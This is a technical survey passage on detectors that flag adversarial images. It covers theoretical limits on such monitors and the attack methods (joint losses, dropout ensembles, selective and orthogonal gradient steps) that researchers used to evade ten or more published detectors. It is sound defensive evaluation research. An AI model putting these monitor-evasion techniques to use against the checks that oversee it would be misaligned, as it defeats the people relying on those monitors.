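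A certified system's reported robustness is a proved lower bound, so it does not depend on which attacks an evaluator tried. Tramèr compared two certified systems on CIFAR-10. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 39% certified robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both comparisons, the detector's accuracy was close to the classifier's at half the distance, which fits the factor of two. Tramèr considers his reduction less informative here, though, because unlimited computing could certainly help to certify a classifier. The proved guarantees were also much weaker than the rates that designers of uncertified monitors reported.

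### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied his test to 14 published detectors. Many reported only a false-positive rate and the share of attacks they missed, so he bounded the risk by adding up every kind of failure:

R_det ≤ false-positive rate + missed-attack rate + error rate on clean inputs

Adding the error rates counts an input twice if it fails in two ways, so this calculation tends to understate the robust accuracy the designers were claiming. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false-positive rate of up to 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks within an ℓ2 distance of 4, and was used with a classifier that had a 5% error rate. Its robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 100 − (20 + 19 + 5) = 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.

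The published results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. He describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but the margins varied widely. A detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% robustness where the best classifier reached 30%, while one by Yu and colleagues implied 7% where the best reached 5%. The other two detectors, by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, implied less robustness than existing classifiers had achieved.

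One claim fails even without the theorem. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8.9 in ℓ2 distance, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which a monitor has no basis for flagging because it is an ordinary image.

Most of the 14 papers measured detection against a fixed set of attacks that did not target the monitor. Tramèr treats those figures as estimates of worst-case risk, because a claim of general robustness has to cover the worst case. The same figures may be accurate as detection rates for attackers unaware of the monitor, in which case they imply nothing surprising about classification. Raghuram and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr's test suggests those were too weak. Other researchers later broke several of the 14 detectors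 with stronger attacks.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires h to handle every copy within ε correctly. A monitor that catches 99% of attacks by people who do not know about it may still miss some copies, and the search in step 2 could land on one of them. The theorem therefore puts no limit on detecting unaware or limited-knowledge attackers, or on a monitor whose evading inputs exist but are too hard to find. Such a monitor would be secure in the way cryptography is, where a key exists but finding it would take too long. Showing this would require evidence that the search is hard, but Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks on published monitors took between minutes and hours.

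Computational hardness results for classification do not carry over to detection either. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. This does not show that learning a robust detector is hard, because converting the detector into a classifier would produce only an inefficient one.

The theorem also requires a metric for measuring the permitted changes. It does not cover adversarial patches, which are altered regions of an image, because people usually measure them by their number of adjoining pixels, which does not obey the triangle inequality. The theorem applies to detectors that judge one input at a time, so it does not cover a stateful monitor.

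### When attacks look like ordinary use

A different limit applies to sequences of inputs as well as single inputs. Let B be the probability distribution of a monitor's observations of benign users, and A the distribution of its observations of attackers. The total variation distance (TV) between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

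Suppose that half of all cases are attacks and the monitor flags the observations in a set F. Its detection rate is A(F) and its false-positive rate is B(F), so its accuracy is

½A(F) + ½(1 − B(F)) = ½(1 + A(F) − B(F))

The best choice of F maximizes A(F) − B(F), and that maximum is TV. The highest possible accuracy is therefore ½(1 + TV), as Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026) note in *SwarmReconGuard*, a study of attackers who spread their requests over many accounts. No monitor can exceed 60% accuracy if TV is 0.2, or do better than guessing if TV is 0.

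The same calculation shows that the detection rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate plus TV. With TV at 0.2 and 5% false positives, the limit is 25%, but actual detection may be much lower. Suppose that near-copies of earlier photos make up 40% of benign uploads and 60% of attackers' uploads, and that the monitor can tell only whether an upload is a near-copy. To keep false positives at 5%, it can flag only one near-copy in eight, so it will detect 7.5% of attacks.

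A longer history can make the two groups easier to separate. If the uploads in this example are independent and the monitor sees 25 from each account, it can flag accounts where at least 13 are near-copies, which raises its accuracy from 60% to about 85%. Tavakkoli and colleagues define A and B over complete streams of observations for this reason. An attacker can respond by using each account only a few times, so the evidence appears only when the monitor considers many accounts together. If even the complete streams match, the defender can collect other information, such as stronger proof of identity, or reveal less in each response.

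### A game between defender and attacker

The attacker partly chooses the distribution A, but imitating ordinary users usually reduces what he gains. A thief who copies a company's files at the pace of a normal employee is hard to notice but gets little data. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) describes this trade-off as a game. The defender moves first and commits to a monitor. The attacker studies it and then chooses his best response, the action with the highest expected reward.

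The monitor can be random. Let c(z) be the probability that it inspects an observation z, and R(z) the attacker's reward if he produces z and escapes inspection. The defender chooses c to minimise the attacker's best expected reward,

max over z of (1 − c(z)) · R(z)

while keeping the average inspection rate for benign activity within the false-positive limit.

If the defender can see exactly what the attacker does, the game has a simple solution. To hold the attacker to an expected reward of v, the defender needs (1 − c(z)) · R(z) ≤ v for every action. The least inspection that achieves this is

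c(z) = max(1 − v/R(z), 0)

Lowering v requires more inspection and produces more false positives, so the defender can use binary search to find the lowest v at which both remain acceptable.

Suppose benign employees upload 10, 25, 50 or 100 megabytes in an hour, with the invented frequencies below, and the false-positive limit is 5%. The solution is v = 20.

| Upload in an hour | Share of benign hours | Probability of inspection | Thief's expected haul |
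|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 87% | 0 | 10 MB |
| 25 MB | 8% | 0.2 | 20 MB |
| 50 MB | 3% | 0.6 | 20 MB |
| 100 MB | 2% | 0.8 | 20 MB |

The false positives come to 1.6% + 1.8% + 1.6% = 5%. A fixed rule that inspected every upload of 50 megabytes or more would also have a 5% false-positive rate, but a thief who knew the rule would upload 25 megabytes an hour and never be inspected. The random monitor limits him to an average of 20, even if he has seen the whole table. He doesn't know only the next random draw, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender to keep secret because it is replaced every time.

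Often the defender cannot see the attacker's action separately. If a thief uses an employee's account, the monitor sees only the two people's combined uploads, and the simple solution no longer applies. For this case, Petrova and colleagues train a neural network. They alternate between searching for the attacker's best response and adjusting the monitor against it, with a penalty for exceeding the false-positive limit.

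They tested the method on 20,000 real queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. An attacker can smuggle out data by hiding it in the names he looks up. They limited false positives to 5% and scored the attacker by an approximate measure of how much data escaped. His best response scored 58.75 against their monitor and 85.83 against the best of four standard anomaly detectors.

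Detection rates alone would not have shown all of this difference. The reported rewards imply that the new monitor and an isolation forest, another of the standard detectors, each caught the attacker's best response about 60% of the time. But the attacker earned 86.74 against the isolation forest because he could send much more data per attempt at the same risk.

These scores are estimates, not proved limits. Petrova and colleagues estimated the best response by sampling 30,000 possible actions, a method they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. Repeating the estimate 10,000 times gave values between 58.37 and 58.75, so it is stable, but the sampling could miss a very narrow weakness every time.

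### A claim of provable detection

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) claim to give the first rigorous theory of when a monitor must detect adversarial images. Their monitor compares the features that the classifier computes from each image with an altered copy of the image. To make the copy, the monitor scales each colour value to a whole number and rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime, with a secret bit for each value deciding the direction. At one setting, for example, 0.38 becomes 38, and then either 37 or 41.

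The idea is that an attack disturbs the two versions differently. For each version, the monitor finds the nearest reference images and measures the distances among them. It then compares the two sets of distances using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one set of points can be matched to those within another. By the main theorem, this discrepancy differs between a clean image and its attacked copy by at least τ, with high probability. A further result is that, if τ is positive and the monitor estimates the discrepancy accurately enough, a suitable threshold separates clean images from attacked ones with few errors.

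The theorem defines τ as the largest of two calculated margins and zero, so τ may not be positive. If both margins are negative, the theorem guarantees only that the discrepancies differ by at least zero, which is always true.

The detailed bounds given by Kaul and colleagues do not support their argument that the margin grows with the square of the perturbation budget. Their main assumption sets an upper limit on how far an attack moves the classifier's features on average, so it allows an attack that hardly moves them. The explicit lower bound in their appendix shrinks as the budget grows and shrinks further if the attack changes the predicted label, so it is weakest for attacks that succeed. Two supporting results also assume that an attacked image keeps the same nearest neighbours, although the monitor's rationale is that an attack moves the image's features towards another class.

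The monitor in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof. It feeds six measurements to a trained classifier instead of applying a threshold to one discrepancy. Three of the six describe an image's position relative to the whole dataset, which the theory does not yet cover.

The complete system handled 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against projected gradient descent. If half of the images were attacks, the error rates on clean and attacked images add up to 10.4%, which gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 90%, provided that no stronger attack exists. Tramèr's test halves the attack budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so this result would imply a classifier with about 90% robust accuracy at 2/255 or 4/255. The best classifiers in Tramèr's 2022 comparison reached 85% and 79% at those budgets. A more likely explanation is that the attack was far from the strongest possible,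 since it targeted the classifier and ignored the monitor.

Kaul and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for their monitor, and its detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. They call these attacks white-box, but the attacker knows only the monitor's design, not its secret bits, so he averages over many guesses about them. His knowledge falls between that of a typical limited-knowledge attacker and a full-knowledge one. Unlike the random draws in the commitment game, the bits stay fixed while the monitor is in use, and replacing them means recomputing the prime version of every reference image. The 84% to 90% accuracy therefore applies only while the bits remain secret, since an attacker who learned them could optimise against the exact monitor in use.

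## Experiments that test the same image detectors against three attackers

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study is the template for experiments of this kind. They tested ten published monitors for image classifiers against unaware, full-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers. Several monitors caught nearly every attack by the unaware attacker. The full-knowledge attacker could evade all ten, but had to alter the images considerably more to evade two of them.

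### One attack method, three attackers

The ten monitors came from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of the ten because the designers had not released their code, even on request. Their classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of the digits in MNIST and 91.5% of the photographs in CIFAR-10.

The attacks all started from a method that Carlini and Wagner had developed earlier. Given an image x and a wrong label t, it searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

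‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance from the original. The loss ℓ compares the classifier's raw scores for the labels, known as logits and written Z:

ℓ(x′) = max( highest Z(x′) among the other labels − Z(x′) for t, −κ )

The loss falls as the score for t rises relative to the other labels, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. With κ at 0, the classifier only just gives the wrong label. A higher κ produces an example that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Such an example requires more change to the image but is more likely to fool a second model too. The constant c, which the attack sets by binary search, balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays close to x and never changes the label, and if c is too large, it moves further from x than necessary.

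This method has no perturbation budget and changes each image as much as necessary. Each test therefore gives both a success rate and a mean distortion, which is the average ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images.

The unaware attacker used this method unchanged. For the full-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner modified the loss so that it was low only for images that both fooled the classifier and passed the monitor.

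For the limited-knowledge attacker, the researchers usually split the training images in half, as in the transfer test described earlier. They trained the defender's system on one half and the attacker's surrogate on the other. The attacker ran the full-knowledge attack on the surrogate, also using the real classifier if the monitor was a separate model, and submitted the resulting images to the defender's system.

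Because the images, the classifier and the basic attack stay the same, these experiments isolate what the monitor adds and how much of that remains when the attacker knows about it. They cannot fully separate the attacker's knowledge from the attacker's skill, because each full-knowledge test depends on the attacker choosing a good loss function.

### An extra label for attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed the design that gives the classifier an extra label for attacks. The defender uses an ordinary classifier to generate attack images, then trains a new network that has the extra label.

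When Carlini and Wagner built this monitor for MNIST, it flagged 98.5% of the images from an unaware attack and correctly labeled about half of the rest, so the joint evasion rate was about 0.75%. A full-knowledge attacker succeeded every time by running the standard attack on the new network, with the extra label as one more label to avoid. The mean distortion was 2.26, about 10% higher than the 2.05 for the ordinary classifier.

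The surrogate attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distortion of 5.3, only 4% more than the 5.1 it needed on a network with no monitor.

Grosse and colleagues had reported much better results for the defense, although they also attacked the defended network directly. One of their attacks was JSMA, which alters a few pixels at a time. Only 16.22% of its images were misclassified without receiving the extra label. They also tried surrogates trained on the defender's own data, which should have been closer copies than Carlini and Wagner's. With JSMA, those surrogate attacks succeeded about 3% of the time if the surrogate lacked the extra label and about 7% if it had one. Their attackers knew at least as much as Carlini and Wagner's did, so greater knowledge cannot explain Carlini and Wagner's higher success rates of 98% and 100%. The networks differed, and JSMA could alter at most 80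 pixels, but the most likely explanation is that JSMA is a weaker attack.

Gong and colleagues had proposed a similar monitor as a separate network, D, and it detected 98% of unaware attacks on MNIST. To attack it with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the monitor into one function, G. It keeps the classifier's scores for the N ordinary labels and adds a score for the label "attack":

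G(x) for "attack" = (Z_D(x) + 1) · highest classifier score

The monitor flags x when its own score, Z_D(x), is above 0. The "attack" score is then the highest; otherwise, an ordinary label has the highest score. So an attacker who gets G to return the label t has both fooled the classifier and passed the monitor. This attack also succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

On CIFAR-10, neither monitor worked well even against an unaware attacker. Detecting 70% of the attacks meant also flagging 40% of benign images. The designers had not claimed that their monitors would work on this dataset.

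### A monitor for the inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. As noted earlier, this monitor's detection rate was 99% against two simple attacks, JSMA and the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single step along the gradient. The rate fell to 81%, with 28% false positives, against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attacker was unaware of the monitor in every case.

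When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack on G evaded this monitor completely. Mean distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not tell the altered photographs from the originals. In the surrogate test, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred between two copies of the monitor. High-confidence examples transferred 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner say they ran this test on MNIST, but the monitor was built for CIFAR-10, so the dataset name may be a mistake.

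Metzen and colleagues had already tried an informed attack. At each step, it gave a weight of 1 − σ to fooling the classifier and σ to fooling the monitor. When σ was 0.3 or 0.4, the monitor's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. They then retrained the monitor against new attacks of this kind, generated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried.

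Carlini and Wagner describe training the monitor with Gong's method, on a prepared set of attack images. Their result therefore confirms that the original monitor is weak but does not measure the retrained one. An accuracy just above 70%, with equal numbers of attack and benign images, would still leave a marketplace with many errors.

### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two measurements that do not require a second neural network. One is kernel density, which puts a number on the comparison of hidden-layer activations described earlier. If φ(x) stands for an image's activations in the last hidden layer, t is the label that the classifier gives x, and X_t is the set of training images with that label, the density is

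K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

where the sum is over the images s in X_t. Here σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. The monitor flags x if K(x) is too low. (Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since density would then rise with distance.)

This monitor detected the unaware attack on MNIST. For the full-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss,

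ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 )

where m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty disappears once x′ has a higher density than half of the training images. They first fooled the classifier in the usual way and then adjusted the resulting image until it passed the monitor. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digits.

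Keeping the monitor's data secret did not stop the attack or increase the distortion compared with the full-knowledge attack. That attack had started from a random sample of 100 training images, less than 5% of the total. In the limited-knowledge test, the defender had 95% of the training data, and the attacker built his own density estimate from the other 5%.

On CIFAR-10, the monitor failed against an attacker who did not know about it. The adversarial image had a higher density than the original photograph in 80% of cases, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92.4% of adversarial images. Both groups used attacks by Carlini and Wagner, but Feinman and colleagues used a version that limits the number of altered pixels. It caused a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.70, far above the 0.169 that the ℓ2 attack needed on an unmonitored CIFAR-10 classifier. Feinman and colleagues'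 classifier was also less accurate, at 82.6%. Larger alterations may well push the activations further from those of normal images, though neither group tested this.

### The dropout monitor and the attack that failed

Feinman and colleagues' other measurement is the total variance of the outputs under dropout. The monitor runs the network L times on the same image and computes

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ F_r(x) ‖²

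where F_r(x) is the list of label probabilities from one random run. The monitor flags x if U exceeds a threshold τ. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the images from the two simple attacks with a false-positive rate below 1%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, still unaware of the monitor, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

For the full-knowledge test, they combined the classifier and the monitor as before, with U(x) − τ in place of the monitor's score in G. The attack failed, and the monitor still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, the paper would have reported that dropout substantially resists an informed attacker.

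The loss function was at fault. The monitor computes U from probabilities instead of logits, and probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search. As a result, no single value of c could balance the loss against the distance from the original image, so gradient descent rarely found a successful example.

Carlini and Wagner dropped the attempt to optimise U directly. The variance is low when every random version of the network gives nearly the same answer, so they looked for an image that would get the label t from all of them. They fixed K random versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and used the total loss over all K:

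ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

Here ℓⱼ is the original loss calculated on version j. An image that fools enough fixed versions will probably fool a new random one too, and the monitor will then measure little disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, although the attacker knew no more about the monitor than in the failed attempt.

The mean distortion was 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the CIFAR-10 figure as a fivefold increase, but the alterations were still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten monitors they had not completely broken.

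Their explanation is that randomness takes away much of the benefit of knowing the parameters. The attacker does not know which units will be switched off, so he needs an image that works on many versions of the network, much as he would if he had only a surrogate. In the surrogate test on MNIST, 90% of the images transferred, rising to 98% when the mean distortion was increased to 4.23, only 15% more distortion than in the full-knowledge attack. That is also less than the 5.1 needed for the ordinary surrogate attack on a network with no monitor. The attacks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that dropout made the surrogate attack harder.

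A later paper, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), reached a similar conclusion about dropout. Networks with dropout are harder to attack, but a white-box attack can still succeed without visibly changing the image.

Feinman and colleagues designed the two measurements to be used together. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, they kept altering each image well after the classifier had mislabelled it. Only 4% of the resulting images had a higher U than their originals, so dropout alone would have been a poor monitor, but 98.8% had a lower density. A combined monitor reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner broke the two measurements separately, which does not prove that the combination would fail. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three defences that combine several components,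 including one built from three independent defences. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combined defences with low distortion.

The table gives the results for the four monitors. Arrows show the change in mean distortion compared with the same kind of attack on an unmonitored network.

| Monitor | Unaware attacker | Full-knowledge attacker | Surrogate attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label, MNIST | 98.5% detected | 100% succeed; 2.05 → 2.26 | 98% succeed; 5.1 → 5.3 |
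| Inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false positives | Attack evades the monitor; 0.169 → 0.227 | 84% transfer, or 98% with 28% more distortion |
| Kernel density, MNIST | Attacks detected, but no rate given | Attack evades the monitor; 2.05 → 3.81 | Attack works with equal distortion |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% detected | 98% succeed; 2.05 → 3.68 | 90% transfer, or 98% at 4.23 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | Attack evades the monitor; distortion rises about fivefold, to 1.1 | Not reported separately |

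Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, but they do not do so consistently. For example, they report 98.5% detection for the extra label without a false-positive rate, although Grosse and colleagues had measured 0.5% for their own version on MNIST. The detection rates in the table therefore do not compare the monitors at the same false-positive rate.

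### What a rise in distortion is worth

An attack with no perturbation budget can succeed every time even when the monitor has made the attacker's task harder. Suppose a marketplace's reviewers notice any alteration above a distance of 3. Without a monitor, an attacker needs distances between 1 and 2.5 for ten photos, so all ten get past the reviewers. With a monitor, he needs distances between 2 and 5, and only three of the ten are below 3. The unlimited attack has a 100% success rate in both cases, but with the monitor, the reviewers catch the other seven photos.

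The mean distortion alone would not show this, because the number of photos that get through depends on how the distances are spread. An evaluator with a particular distortion budget needs the success rate within that budget. The means in the table are also upper limits on the average distortion an attacker needs, since a better search might find a closer image that works equally well.

Whether the changes are visible depends more on the final distortion than on how much it rose. They became visible for the density monitor on MNIST, where distortion less than doubled, but not for the dropout monitor on CIFAR-10, where it rose about fivefold. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 3.81 spread evenly over an MNIST image would change every pixel by about 14% of the full range, compared with 7% for a distortion of 2.05. On CIFAR-10, the dropout monitor's distortion of 1.1 would change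 each colour value by only 2%, or about 5 steps out of 255.

The baseline used to judge a defense also matters. Bhagoji and colleagues tried to protect a classifier by reducing each MNIST image to a few principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the training images. A network using 25 components was nearly three times as robust as the same kind of network using all 784. But both were fully connected networks, a simple design that suits images poorly. Carlini and Wagner found that the 25-component network was still less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images.

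### Why MNIST misled

Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the later principal components, the patterns that account for very little of the variation in normal images. Carlini and Wagner found the same on MNIST, where the monitor detected attacks designed without knowledge of it.

They traced the difference between normal and adversarial images to the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels at the border are almost always zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Typical attacks leave faint marks at the border, which the monitor detected. An attacker could evade it by changing only the earlier components. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such empty border, and the difference disappeared.

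Density also worked better on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the density monitor is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training examples closest to it, and earlier work had found a very similar method effective on MNIST. Dropout was an exception, detecting more unaware attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Some monitors did badly on both datasets even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Li and Li's monitor ran a series of tests on the principal components of inner layers and rejected any image that failed one. On ImageNet, the first test had caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. Against the stronger attack, it caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false positives. The full series would have flagged 92% of benign MNIST images and 98% of benign CIFAR-10 images.

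Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares a whole batch of images with normal ones. They found that 50 to 100 adversarial images were usually enough to reveal an attack. Carlini and Wagner created adversarial images that passed the same test in batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They judged six of the ten monitors significantly less effective than their designers had believed, even against an unaware attacker.

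The last of the ten detectors, also from Li and Li, blurred each image before classifying it. On MNIST, this undid 80% of the low-confidence attacks by an attacker unaware of the defense. But blurring acts as an extra layer at the start of the network, and an attacker who accounted for that layer needed no extra distortion.

### Larger models and other data

A successful attack shows that a monitor can be evaded on that dataset and with that classifier, provided that Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the monitor faithfully. It is weaker evidence about larger images and models. Carlini and Wagner ran no monitors on ImageNet and instead cited earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. Those findings concern classifiers alone, so they do not show how much more distortion an attacker would need to evade a monitor as well. Metzen and colleagues tested their monitor on ten ImageNet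 classes, but only against attackers unaware of it. Its accuracy was at least 85% against all but one of the attacks, for which it was no better than chance.

Results can change considerably with other kinds of data. Grosse and colleagues also tested their extra label on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features. Without the label, a direct attack needed to change 2.3 features on average to pass malware off as benign or the reverse. Training with the label raised this average to 5.8 but did not stop the attack. Attacks built on a surrogate without the label succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 35.8% when the surrogate had it. Knowing the monitor's design therefore helped the attacker much more than on MNIST, where the corresponding figures were about 3% and 7%. These tests let the attacker change any feature, without checking that the altered app would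 still run.

Later researchers have still applied rankings from one kind of data to another. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) uses density and dropout on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and cites earlier evidence that they were the most robust of ten defences against white-box attacks. That description matches Carlini and Wagner's ranking, which is based on handwritten digits and small photographs. Density had already failed on the photographs in their tests.

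## Checking whether a joint attack was strong enough

A high detection rate against a full-knowledge attacker may be due to a poor search by the attacker rather than a good monitor. For example, Carlini and Wagner would have overrated the dropout monitor if they had stopped at their first loss function.

### The weighted objective

Projected gradient descent keeps an image within the perturbation budget by moving stray pixels back to the budget's edge. The images that pass a monitor form no simple shape, so the attacker cannot just move a stray image back among them. The usual answer is to add the monitor's score to the loss and minimise the total:

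L(f, x′, t) + λ g(x′)

The weight λ sets how much the monitor counts relative to the classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues argue that this objective often leads to what they call perturbation waste, in which an image satisfies one condition by a wider margin than necessary but fails the other.

Suppose the marketplace's attacker can make ten units of change to his rifle photo. He needs four units to fool the classifier and three to get under the monitor's threshold. If he uses a units on the classifier and b on the monitor, the search minimizes the weighted objective (4 − a) + λ(3 − b). When λ is below 1, each unit lowers the total more if it goes to the classifier, so the search puts all ten there and the monitor flags the photo. When λ is above 1, all ten go to the monitor and the classifier still labels the photo "prohibited". When λ is 1, every way of dividing the ten units gives the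 same total, so the objective doesn't distinguish the divisions that work from those that don't. An evaluator who tried λ at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 would record four failures, even though seven of the ten units are enough to evade the system.

Real losses are curved, so some values of λ usually work, but the attacker does not know them in advance and they can change during the search. For example, a photo with only two pixels might have ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇g = (−3, 1) at one point in the search, so the gradients have opposite signs for the first pixel. A small step against ∇L + λ∇g lowers the classifier's loss only if λ is below 1.25, and lowers the monitor's score only if λ is above 0.8. If the monitor's gradient later becomes ten times as large, the workable range shifts to between 0.08 and 0.125, so no single λ works at both points.

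### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues got rid of λ. In their selective attack, each step uses only one of the two gradients:

- if f(x) ≠ t, step against ∇L
- if f(x) = t, step against ∇g

The attacker optimizes against the classifier until it gives the label t, then against the monitor, and returns to the classifier if the label changes from t. The relative size of the gradients no longer matters. In the ten-unit example, the search uses four units on the classifier, leaving six for the monitor, which needs only three.

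Selective steps can still undo each other. In the two-pixel example, with a step size of 0.1, a step against ∇L lowers the classifier's loss by about 1.0 but raises the monitor's score by 0.8. The next step, against ∇g, lowers the score by 1.0 but raises the loss by 0.8. After two steps, the loss and the score have each fallen by only about 0.2.

The orthogonal attack deals with this by removing from the chosen gradient the part that lies along the other one. While the classifier still resists, the attacker steps against

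∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

and once it gives the label t, he uses the same formula with L and g exchanged. (The paper's printed formula reverses the usual notation for this projection.) In the example, the first direction is (3, 1) + 0.8 × (−3, 1) = (0.6, 1.8). A step of 0.1 against it lowers the loss by 0.36 and leaves the monitor's score where it was. The matching step for the monitor lowers its score by 0.36 and leaves the loss alone. After two steps the attacker has gained 0.36 on each, compared with 0.2 before.

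This holds only for small steps, because both gradients change as the photo changes. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing and the orthogonal attack stalls.

### Re-testing four monitors

Bryniarski and colleagues used the two attacks on four monitors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence (Shan and colleagues, 2020) trains the classifier with planted weaknesses, patterns of small squares that push any image towards a particular label. A gradient search should find these first, and the monitor looks for the activations they cause.
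- Dense Layer Analysis (Sperl and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (Tian and colleagues, 2021) compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which sees a transformed version of the image.
- A monitor by Liu and colleagues (2019) borrows from the study of hidden messages in images and measures how neighbouring pixels differ.

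The table gives the better result of the two attacks in each column. The exception is the neighbouring-pixel monitor, which was so slow that only the orthogonal attack was run on it. SR@5 and SR@50 are the attack success rates at false-positive rates of 5% and 50%. The two ℓ∞ budgets, 0.01 and 0.031, are about 2.5/255 and 8/255.

| Monitor | Attack success reported earlier | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@50, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 0.031 | SR@50, budget 0.031 |
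|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

The honeypot's figure rose from 2% to 100% within the same budget. Even at a threshold that rejects half of all honest uploads, more than nine in ten attacks got through. Every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label should find the task even easier. The honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis designers confirmed that the new images worked.

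The result for the neighbouring-pixel monitor is less direct. The designers' code was hard to use, so Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the monitor and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. They showed that pixel differences of this kind are a poor basis for detection, which is slightly different from breaking the published monitor.

The choice between the two attacks also mattered a great deal. Against Dense Layer Analysis with the smaller budget, the selective attack had an SR@5 of 83% and the orthogonal attack only 37%. Against the honeypot at a 50% false-positive rate, the orthogonal attack did better, with 93% to the selective attack's 50.5%. In each comparison, the attacker's knowledge and budget were the same for both attacks. An evaluator who had run only the weaker attack would have reported about half the success rate of the stronger one, and the report would have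 shown no sign of the error. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly to new monitors.

### Thirteen defences and their designers' attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, aiming for a variety of ideas, and attacked them again. They say almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but their own summaries mention three papers without any.

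They got around all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. Some accuracy could remain after a successful attack. One defence claimed 57% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the new attack reduced this to 43.9%. The underlying classifier scored 42.5% without the defence, so the defence had added almost nothing to a classifier that was already fairly robust.

Five of the thirteen rejected suspicious inputs and so count as monitors here. The original attacks on them failed for several reasons.

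One monitor had a separate detector for each label and used only the detector for the label that the classifier gave. Its designers' joint attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, which used up most of the budget on detectors that the monitor would not use. Tramèr and colleagues tried each wrong label in turn and attacked only the classifier and that label's detector. The system's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 30% to 11%.

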